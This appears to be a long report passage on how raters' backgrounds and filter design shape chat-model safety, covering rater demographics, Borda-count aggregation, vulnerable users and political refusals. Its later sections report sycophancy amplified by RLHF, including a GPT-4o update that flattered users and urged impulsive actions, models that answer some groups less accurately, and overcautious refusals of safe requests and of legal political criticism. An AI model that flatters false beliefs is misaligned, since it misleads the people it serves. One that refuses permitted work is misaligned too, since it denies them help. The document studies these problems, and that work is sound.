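To reach 65 percent precision for group B without losing recall, the company would have to cut wrong flags for that group from about 100 to 10. The false positive rate for group B would then be 0.1 percent, and harmless messages about group A would be ten times as likely to be blocked as those about group B. Raising the threshold for group B alone would also usually improve precision, but the filter would catch less abuse against that group. All three measures can match across the groups only if both have the same share of undesired messages or the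 filter never flags a harmless one. A more accurate filter makes the differences smaller in practice but can't remove them.

The company therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most for each use. Equal false positive rates matter most to people who write harmless messages, equal recall matters most to the targets of abuse, and equal precision matters most when a flag can lead to someone losing their account. I would put the false positive rate first when a filter blocks answers in a chat product, because few of the messages are abusive and each wrong block denies the user an answer. Recall deserves more weight on a forum where people attack one another.

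Speakers of African American English often need a filter both to wrongly flag fewer of their messages to friends and to catch racist messages they may receive. Sabadin and colleagues point out that making a filter less sensitive to the dialect protects its speakers' own writing but also lets through more of the abuse aimed at them.

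## Whose judgements are built into the labels and ratings?

Filters and chat models learn from people's labels and rankings, respectively, so the choice of raters affects both. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They describe this group as "clearly not representative" of everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

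### OpenAI's forty raters

Applicants took a screening test. OpenAI's researchers checked how often each applicant agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, and they graded the applicants' own answers to delicate requests. The rough pass marks were 75 percent agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge and relied on their answers.

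Testing for agreement with the researchers removes careless applicants. It also removes careful ones who would have ranked the responses differently for good reasons.

Nineteen raters answered an anonymous survey about themselves.

| Trait | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, the rest from seven other countries |
| Age | 74% under 35, 5% aged 55 to 64, none over 64 |
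| Education | 89% with a university degree |

With so few respondents, 5 percent is a single person, and about half the team is missing from the figures.

Ouyang and colleagues think that English may have made up 99 percent or more of the data, though an automatic classifier put the share at 96 percent. Raters generally skipped prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, though they sometimes used a translation service for simple requests in languages they did not speak.

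The preferences of OpenAI's researchers and customers mattered as well as those of the raters. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the rankings, and for most of the project they came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. In the published paper, Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the raters and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

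### What agreement among raters can show

Two training raters who compared the same responses agreed 72.6 percent of the time. Either mistakes or real differences in preference could produce that rate. If all raters share one standard but each picks the better response only 84 percent of the time, two of them will agree in about 0.84² + 0.16², or 73 percent, of cases. If nobody makes mistakes, but 84 percent of raters always prefer one kind of response and 16 percent always prefer the other, the agreement rate is also about 73 percent.

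A company could distinguish these cases by having many people judge each pair and checking whether the same people keep dissenting. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one person each.

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second set of raters, who produced no training data. Their verdicts on InstructGPT were similar to those of the training raters, and they agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time. The researchers also divided the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups used in training.

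These results are good evidence that InstructGPT had not simply learned the quirks of forty individuals, but much weaker evidence about other populations' preferences, because the held-out raters came from the same two vendors. Both groups had found the same kind of online work, accepted the pay on offer and followed instructions from the same company. People over 65, for example, might want fuller explanations than younger people do. If neither group included anyone over 65, comparing their ratings would not reveal that difference.

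The held-out raters had not taken the screening test, so the experiment shows that screening alone did not produce the preference for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say they need to study broader groups of users, as well as prompts on which people disagree about the right behaviour.

### Who finds a conversation unsafe?

The labels used to train filters also depend on who does the labelling. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues found that African American and LGBTQ raters differed significantly from other raters in how toxic they judged comments to be. Most labelling projects collect only three to five judgements per text, too few to compare groups.

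For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) chose 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and had every rater judge every conversation. They excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving the same answer throughout. For a second set of 990 conversations, they used raters in the United States and India.

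Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made that rater's judgement of the conversation "unsafe". About 60 percent of the judgements on the 350 conversations were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

Google's own safety experts had also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels conflicted with the raters' majority view in 34 percent of cases. The experts were stricter in most of these cases. They labelled 30 percent of all the conversations unsafe when most raters considered them safe, and 4 percent safe when most raters considered them unsafe. A filter that learned the experts' labels perfectly would therefore flag many conversations that most of these raters would accept. That may be the right choice for some products, since experts may recognise dangers that other people miss.

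With a small panel, the label depends partly on which raters happen to be chosen. If 40 percent of people consider a conversation unsafe, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe about 32 percent of the time. A panel of a hundred would nearly always label it safe, which is more consistent but leaves out the 40 percent who disagree.

Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic traits mattered more than others, and they caution that some of the disagreement may come from errors or badly designed questions. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that ethnicity affected safety ratings only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the harm. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. A company that compared all Asian raters with White raters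 could miss both differences because they partly cancel out.

### Judgements of images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study of generated images for *Whose View of Safety?*, which introduced the DIVE dataset. They recruited raters from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. The 637 raters who remained after quality checks judged 1,000 prompt-image pairs on a five-point scale of harm, with about 32 ratings per pair.

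The average differences between groups were small. The researchers measured them as the probability that a member of one group gives a higher harm score than a member of another, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18 to 27 higher than 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

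A rater's gender or ethnicity is therefore a weak predictor of how that person will score a particular image. The gaps were narrower when raters estimated what other people would find harmful, so a company that asks its raters to imagine a typical user's reaction may record less disagreement than if it asked for their own reactions.

Combinations of traits again mattered more than single traits. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as they agreed with everyone else. For all raters in that age range, the ratio was barely above 1.

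Small average differences between groups of raters can still change labels when a company reduces several scores to one verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. South Asian panels, Latino panels and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 images for bias that the other panel usually passed, or about one in twenty of the 450 images in that category.

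Rastogi and colleagues also compared the DIVE raters with people trained in a safety policy and with two automatic filters. The policy-trained raters and both filters missed many of the images that the DIVE raters judged harmful in the bias category. The policy-trained raters did better on violent and sexual images. The researchers did not know the backgrounds of the policy-trained raters, so the difference could come from the policy, the raters' experience or both.

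All these figures probably overstate disagreement about ordinary images, because the researchers deliberately selected images on which earlier raters had been divided.

### Preferences among chat models

A study of preferences for whole answers found larger effects. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models, from a set of 21, answered each opening message, and participants scored the answers on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

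The models' ranking depended on who was judging. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

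Some of this movement is noise, since the order of the top ten models changed even between random samples of 100 people. But people who asked the same thing still disagreed about which answers were good, as in one cluster of prompts where seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated choosing one model for everybody by letting a sample of participants pick its favourite and measuring how well that model served other people. For the US population, a sample of 100 men made worse choices than a representative sample of 100. A sample of 100 White participants appeared to do better than the representative sample for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not White. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the White sample and missed this difference.

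No choice of raters could have satisfied most people with a single model. When US participants chose between the most popular model and three others, they picked it at most 45 percent of the time. The figure would have been 25 percent if all four had been equally good.

The sample had a wide reach but leaned towards White, Western and educated people. The participants were all English-speaking online workers, so the sample excluded people who speak no English, who may differ more from InstructGPT's raters.

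### Whose opinions do tuned models express?

Another way to look for raters' influence is to give a model an opinion survey and compare its answers with the public's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 demographic groups.

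For each question, they recorded the probability that a model gave to each option and measured how far those probabilities were from a group's answers. The distance *W* is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it has to move. With *N* options, the score is

alignment = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the public divides evenly between the two extremes. If a model always answers "a great deal", half of its probability has to move three steps to match the public. *W* is therefore 1.5 and the score is 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match.

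Averaged over all the questions, each of the 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any of the models was. These are the scores for OpenAI's base model, davinci, and for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
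| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched every group in the table less well than the base model did. Its scores fell least for liberals and people with high incomes, so those groups ended up closest to it. The usual summary is that human feedback moved OpenAI's models towards liberal and wealthy opinion. This is correct about how the groups rank but omits that the match got worse for all of them.

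The decline was partly because text-davinci-003 typically assigned over 99 percent of its probability to a single option. For instance, it assigned over 99 percent to approval of Joe Biden, which is far more uniform than the view of any real group of Democrats. Santurkar and colleagues describe such answers as close to a caricature.

The OpenAI models best matched groups that resembled the raters in the InstructGPT survey in some respects, such as education. This does not prove that the raters caused the change, because OpenAI had not published who rated its commercial models. Every model matched people over 65 poorly, including base models that had no raters, so part of that gap must come from the original training text. The AI21 model with human feedback stayed close to the base models, which suggests that the direction of the shift depends on how a company carries out the training.

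Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) extended the question beyond the United States in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They found that fine-tuning on preferences created disparities between dialects of English and between opinions from different countries, but it also improved the models' abilities in several languages.

These models are now old and their scores do not describe current products, but researchers still use the method. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares newer base models with further-trained ones on Pew survey data. It scores the full spread of opinion within each group because a single typical answer can reduce the group to a stereotype. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines whose opinions reward models favour, which tests more directly what the models have learned from raters' comparisons.

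People disagree about whether a survey is a good test of a chat model. A survey makes the model pick an option, whereas a user who asks about gun laws may get a summary of both sides. In Santurkar and colleagues' test, models trained with human feedback declined to answer as little as 1 or 2 percent of the time, although developers train such models to avoid taking sides. A question's format can also affect a model's answer, but the results held when the researchers changed the prompts and the order of the options. They acknowledge they could not tell whether the same leanings would appear in open conversation.

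I find the surveys more convincing as evidence that the models' answers have become less varied than as evidence that the models lean politically. A product's written policy can stop a model from volunteering political opinions, but a model that nearly always gives the same answer to a question will do so on other subjects too.

### How 60 percent becomes 96 percent

Pooling raters' comparisons can produce this loss of variety by itself. Suppose that people disagree about how a chat model should answer a certain question. Answer A is short and direct, and answer B is longer and more cautious. Sixty percent of raters prefer A nine times in ten, and the other 40 percent prefer B nine times in ten. A then wins

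0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

or 58 percent of comparisons. A reward model that fits these comparisons gives A a score higher than B's by log(0.58 / 0.42), or 0.32. If the two answers were equally likely before fine-tuning and the KL penalty has a weight of β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model prefers A by a ratio of e<sup>0.32/0.1</sup>, or about 25 to 1. It gives answer A about 96 percent of the time.

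If users have the same preferences as the raters, those in the larger group get the answer they would have rejected about 13 percent of the time, compared with about 87 percent for those in the smaller group.

The result also depends heavily on who the raters are.

| Raters who favour A | Comparisons A wins | Score gap | Tuned model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |
| 55% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
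| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 45% | 46% | −0.16 | 17% |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 | 4% |

With a team of 40 raters, the first and fourth rows differ by six people. Replacing six raters who favour A with six who favour B would change the model's usual answer for every user.

These figures describe the ideal solution, which a real training run does not reach. The first row would be the same if every rater picked A 58 percent of the time, but in that case hardly anyone would mind getting A.

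### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a general account of this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instruction the rater was following.

A reward model trained in the usual way on pooled comparisons provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a rater prefers it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can fit any pattern, and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair of responses.

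With two responses, the Borda winner is the one that wins more comparisons, but with three it can be a response that most raters rank below another. For example, if 60 percent of raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, B wins even though 60 percent of raters prefer A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
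| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, though 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. This may well be a good outcome, since nobody ranks B last. But if the developer had left out C from the comparisons, a response that nobody ranks first, A would have scored highest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent who favour A falsely rank C above B, the averages become 60 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 50 percent for C, and A wins. This incentive matters more if a company collects ratings from users who care about the result than if it pays contractors who will never use the product.

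The Borda count also takes little account of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. If most raters come from richer families, they will prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families, and the chatbot will learn to leave it out.

Suppose that mentioning the grant slightly annoys 80 percent of raters, who value it at −1 point each, but is worth 50 points to each of the other 20 percent, the poorer students. Mentioning it has an average value of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 50, or 9.2 points, but loses 80 percent of comparisons. If it were worth only 2 points to the poorer students, the average would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be right. The comparisons would be identical in both cases, which is why Siththaranjan and colleagues can prove that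 no method that learns only from such comparisons will always recover the average value. They also warn that giving extra weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme preferences decide the answer.

Their experiments found hidden context in real data. They used Anthropic's 2022 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness to train reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response. With only the helpfulness data, the text of the conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores, and with only the harmlessness data, it accounted for 77 percent. When they mixed the two without saying which was which, the figure fell to 53 percent.

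An ordinary reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with under 4 percent for a model trained on harmlessness data alone. The model trained on both was rewarding some harmful responses for being helpful.

### Where people share standards

A reasonable reply is that most requests don't divide people in this way. Someone who asks for a summary in two paragraphs wants two accurate paragraphs, whatever their age or country. Siththaranjan and colleagues' own results support part of this reply. The researchers prove that pooling raters' judgements ranks responses by their average value if raters differ only by random variation that is much the same for every response, as is often the case with ordinary carelessness.

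Ouyang and colleagues' raters marked 7.7 percent of the prompts that trained InstructGPT's reward model as asking for an opinion and 1.1 percent as asking for a moral judgement. About 26 percent contained an explicit requirement that anyone can check, such as a word limit. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, participants around the world strongly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100.

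They disagreed about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values. The average rating was 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. Shared standards can also conceal local assumptions. In the instructions for its final evaluation, OpenAI had to remind raters that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" is not necessarily the president of the United States. A pool of American raters might have agreed with one another and never noticed either mistake.

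The reply is therefore strongest for tasks with checkable results, and much weaker for advice, humour, politics, religion and judgements of offence. Those are a minority of requests, but at InstructGPT's rate, about 77,000 in a million prompts would ask for an opinion.

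## Which harms do both tools miss?

A chat model's answer can pass a filter, please the raters and still hurt the person who reads it. Suppose a woman asks how to lose weight before the summer, and the model suggests cutting calories, weighing her food and exercising every day. A rater would probably score this well, because it is clear and suits most adults. It also falls outside every category of undesired content. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines listed eating disorders under self-harm, but ordinary dieting advice doesn't promote eating disorders. But if the woman has an eating disorder, the advice could make her illness worse.

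### Advice that suits most people

A filter that knows nothing about the reader can at best estimate the average harm to everyone who might have sent the request. For request *x* and response *y*, that average is

expected harm = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> P(*u* | *x*) · *h*(*y*, *u*)

Here *h*(*y*, *u*) is the harm that the response does to a user of type *u*, and P(*u* | *x*) is the probability that the user is of that type. In an invented example, a diet plan does no harm to 97 percent of the people who ask for it and harm of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the other 3 percent. The expected harm is 0.024. A threshold low enough to stop this plan would also stop a lot of other health advice.

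Sometimes the wording of a request suggests that the sender is vulnerable. For example, people in pro-anorexia communities write "UGW" for "ultimate goal weight". If vulnerable people are fifty times as likely as others to use the abbreviation, seeing it in a request raises the probability that the sender is vulnerable from 3 to 61 percent, and the expected harm to 0.49.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a user's circumstances affect the safety of a chat model's answers. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money, without giving any information about the user. Health care and finance professionals had invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then scored the safety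 of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

| Client's vulnerability | Score for a generic user | Score for this client |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | 5 | About 5 on money, 4 on health |
| High | 5 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The exact scores depend on the instructions to o3, which the researchers did not formally validate against human experts. But the score for highly vulnerable clients fell for all three models on both subjects.

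Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close the gap by describing their situation. Adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question did not fully close it, either with the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice or with those that regular users of chat models said they would be most likely to mention.

A model can also have the relevant fact and not act on it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models by pairing a user's profile with a request that would be harmless from most people, such as a pregnant user's order for beer. The 157 profiles covered medical conditions and criminal records. On average, the models refused only 18.6 percent of the requests that were unsafe for that user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 63.8 percent, but it also refused about 30 percent of the safe ones. Three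 versions of the filter Llama Guard caught between 4 and 6 percent of the unsafe requests, presumably because their categories describe texts rather than readers.

Those models are old, and the test counts a refusal as the only safe response. In one of its examples, a person convicted of arson asks for the best way to start a fire quickly. A refusal might prevent a crime, but it would also deny help with a campfire to everyone with such a conviction. Refusal is also a poor goal in health. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, warn that a model that rejects every question about food or exercise may treat ordinary concerns as illness and withhold useful guidance.

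Wang and colleagues tested how models answer when the clues are real, using 97 questions from an online pro-anorexia forum and three open models, GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. They asked the models each question once on its own and 16 times with a short user biography in the style that members of such communities use. The biographies varied the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI), and 70 percent also mentioned an eating disorder, for instance by saying the user was relapsing.

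Claude graded every response on seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping to hide symptoms. A low-risk grade earned 2 points, a medium-risk grade 1 and a high-risk grade 0, and the safety score was the total divided by 14. High-risk responses were about twice as common when the question came without a biography, so the models often missed the signs of illness in the question itself. An explicit mention of an eating disorder raised the safety score by 10 to 14 points.

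A dangerous answer can still score well. A response with six low-risk grades and one high-risk grade scores 12 out of 14, or 86 percent. Because all the questions came from a forum where most people are vulnerable, the study also doesn't show how often the same models would treat a healthy person's question about dieting as a symptom.

Researchers have extended this kind of test to other settings. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) pairs a harmless-looking picture with a harmless-looking question and hides the fact that makes the combination risky, such as the user's age or health. *CASTLE* (2026) compares answers to students with and without personal information, in English and Chinese, on subjects including emotional health and dependence on AI for learning. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) warns that even neutral questions about healthy eating can draw out language that feeds a vulnerable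 reader's intrusive thoughts about food.

### Distress that builds over many messages

Few conversations involve a crisis, but chat products have so many users that these conversations still involve many people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Six months earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company reported 500 million weekly users, and 0.15 percent of that number is 750,000 people a week.

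OpenAI had consulted more than 170 clinicians and written detailed guides to good and bad responses, which it used to train and test a new version of GPT-5. The table compares this version with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on automated tests, and with the older GPT-4o as judged by clinicians. The test conversations were deliberately difficult.

| Kind of conversation | Weekly users | Responses that met OpenAI's guides, old and new GPT-5 | Undesired responses compared with GPT-4o |
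|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77%, then 91% | 52% fewer |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27%, then 92% | 39% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 0.15% | 50%, then 97% | 42% fewer |

These are substantial improvements, but the evaluations measure whether a response matches OpenAI's description of a good one, not what happened to the person afterwards. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of responses, about as often as InstructGPT's raters agreed on everyday requests, so even experts often disagree about what a good response is.

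Long conversations are harder to keep safe than single messages, partly because a small error rate adds up over many messages. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. In October, the company estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations.

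OpenAI published its August statement on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. Their *First Amended Complaint* argues that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single prompts. According to the complaint, the model scored 100 percent on such tests of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, but only 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several turns.

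According to Tech Policy Press's summary of the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50 percent confidence and 23 with over 90 percent. The parents allege that the systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that, after months of messages about suicide, the filter gave a self-harm score of zero to the last photograph their son uploaded, which showed his preparations.

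OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Fortune (2025), reporting on the original complaint, says the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

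If the flag counts are right, the filter often detected the subject, and the failure was mainly in how the product responded. A rule applied to each message separately treats the 377th flag like the first. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand would produce only about ten flags in 10,000 harmless messages, so a count in the hundreds is strong evidence of something unusual. A crisis counsellor or a novelist might collect as many, however, so the count doesn't prove danger. Someone would have to read the conversation to tell the difference, which would reduce users' privacy somewhat.

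The parents and the company also disagree about what a model should do when a user mentions suicide. OpenAI's guidelines required a refusal until May 2024, when the company replaced this rule with an instruction to give users a space "to feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. In their complaint, the parents object that this change put engagement ahead of safety. But a bare refusal is also dangerous, because it can end the only conversation in which a person has admitted to being in trouble. It is difficult for a model to stay in the conversation without helping with the plan, and it has to do this hundreds of times in a row.

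By May 2026, OpenAI was using what it calls safety summaries to help address risks that only become clear over time, but so far only for self-harm and harm to others. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. The company still described recognising risks that emerge over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

### When agreement earns the reward

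Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false or unwise. A sentence such as "You're right to trust your instincts" contains nothing for a content filter to flag. Fine-tuning with human feedback can make sycophancy more common. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even when the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

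Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a preference grows in training. As with the divided votes described earlier, a difference *g* between two scores multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e<sup>*g*/β</sup>, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If the model agreed with a false belief in a share *q* of its answers before training, and all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, the share afterwards is

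*q* · e<sup>*g*/β</sup> / ( *q* · e<sup>*g*/β</sup> + 1 − *q* )

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60 percent of comparisons, which gives *g* = log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41.

| β | Model that agreed 20% of the time | Model that agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 65% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 37% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore produce a model that agrees with most false beliefs. The right-hand column shows that a model that can already answer correctly takes longer to start agreeing with them. Real training runs stop before reaching these idealized figures.

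Training can make a model agree more often even if raters dislike agreement on average. For example, a model might have ten agreeing answers and one correction to choose from. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 55 percent of the time, but prefer the tenth only 5 percent of the time. The ten answers then score an average of 0.11 points below the correction. If the model initially agreed 20 percent of the time, using the ten answers equally often, training at β = 0.2 would raise that to 38 percent, because the model would drop the tenth answer and give the other nine more often.

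Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and, for each question, had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers from a chat model and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the rest. Reward models trained on raters' comparisons therefore often score correct answers higher, but they fail to do so on a large minority of questions.

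The researchers suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this. If they are right, a company that replaces hired raters with its own users will get a more flattering model.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse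 in some cases.

OpenAI's checks before release had not caught the model's sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as one would expect of a model that pleases people. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' ratings. It finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the system prompt two days later to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

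Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that would prevent training from making sycophancy worse. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the simple case above, λ equals the score difference of 0.41, so the model would keep agreeing 20 percent of the time. The correction requires a reliable way to detect both the agreement and the falsehood. The researchers present it as theory and have not yet tested it in training.

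Sycophancy remains common. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (November 2026) reported that in a study backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back.

### Worse answers with nothing offensive in them

A model can also serve some people worse than others through answers that look acceptable. Wang and colleagues summarise several earlier studies of this. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models responded to African American English with negative stereotypes and less favourable judgements, even when the text didn't state the writer's race. This bias affects how the model assesses the writer, so it is a separate problem from filters that wrongly flag the dialect.

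Poole-Dayan and colleagues added short user profiles before factual questions. The models' answers were less accurate and less truthful when the profile described someone with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States. The people who most need correct explanations may therefore be less likely to get them. Tamkin and colleagues varied age, race and gender across 70 high-stakes decisions and also found discriminatory patterns. But the size and even the direction of such effects can depend on whether a test conveys identity through a name or an explicit label, so one test cannot establish how a model treats a group in general.

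In a 2026 experiment, Wang and colleagues found that the safety of answers to identical questions differed significantly by race, gender and BMI. BMI made by far the largest difference. The pattern fits the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin White women, and a model that relied on that stereotype would protect heavier, male, Black and Asian users less well.

The language of a question can also change the substance of the answer. A *Nature* study of May 2026 by scholars at American universities found that US-built models are vulnerable to foreign government influence through training text in other languages. When the researchers asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that people generally don't consider it one, but when they asked in Chinese, it said that this depends on the definition of democracy (Associated Press, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt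 restrictions on online speech*, ABC News, 2026). The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

In normal operation, neither tool can detect unequal treatment of users from different backgrounds. A filter scores the response one user received and has no access to what another user would have received. A rater compares two responses to the same prompt, so the user's background is the same for both. The difference appears only when someone repeatedly sends pairs of questions that are identical except for one detail about the user.

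Detecting a modest gap in accuracy between two kinds of user takes a large test. Suppose a model answers 100 matched questions for each kind. It gets 70 right for both, 16 wrong for both, 10 right only for the first kind and 4 right only for the second, so its accuracy is 80 percent for the first and 74 percent for the second. Only the 14 questions with different results help show whether the gap is real. If the model treated both kinds of user alike, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would still happen about 18 percent of the time. With 1,000 questions and a split of 100 to 40, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

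### A pamphlet against one leader but not another

A refusal can be unequal in the same way. In July 2026, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reported on ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the models in English, from an Australian internet address, to write flyers and poems critical of various governments and leaders.

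The models refused 14 percent of these requests about places where criticism is legal, such as Chile, Japan and the United Kingdom, and 34 percent of those about places that punish it, such as Cambodia, China and Saudi Arabia. The Associated Press reports that Claude would make a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to make one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. A model could therefore apply Thai restrictions to a protester in Brisbane, where they have no force.

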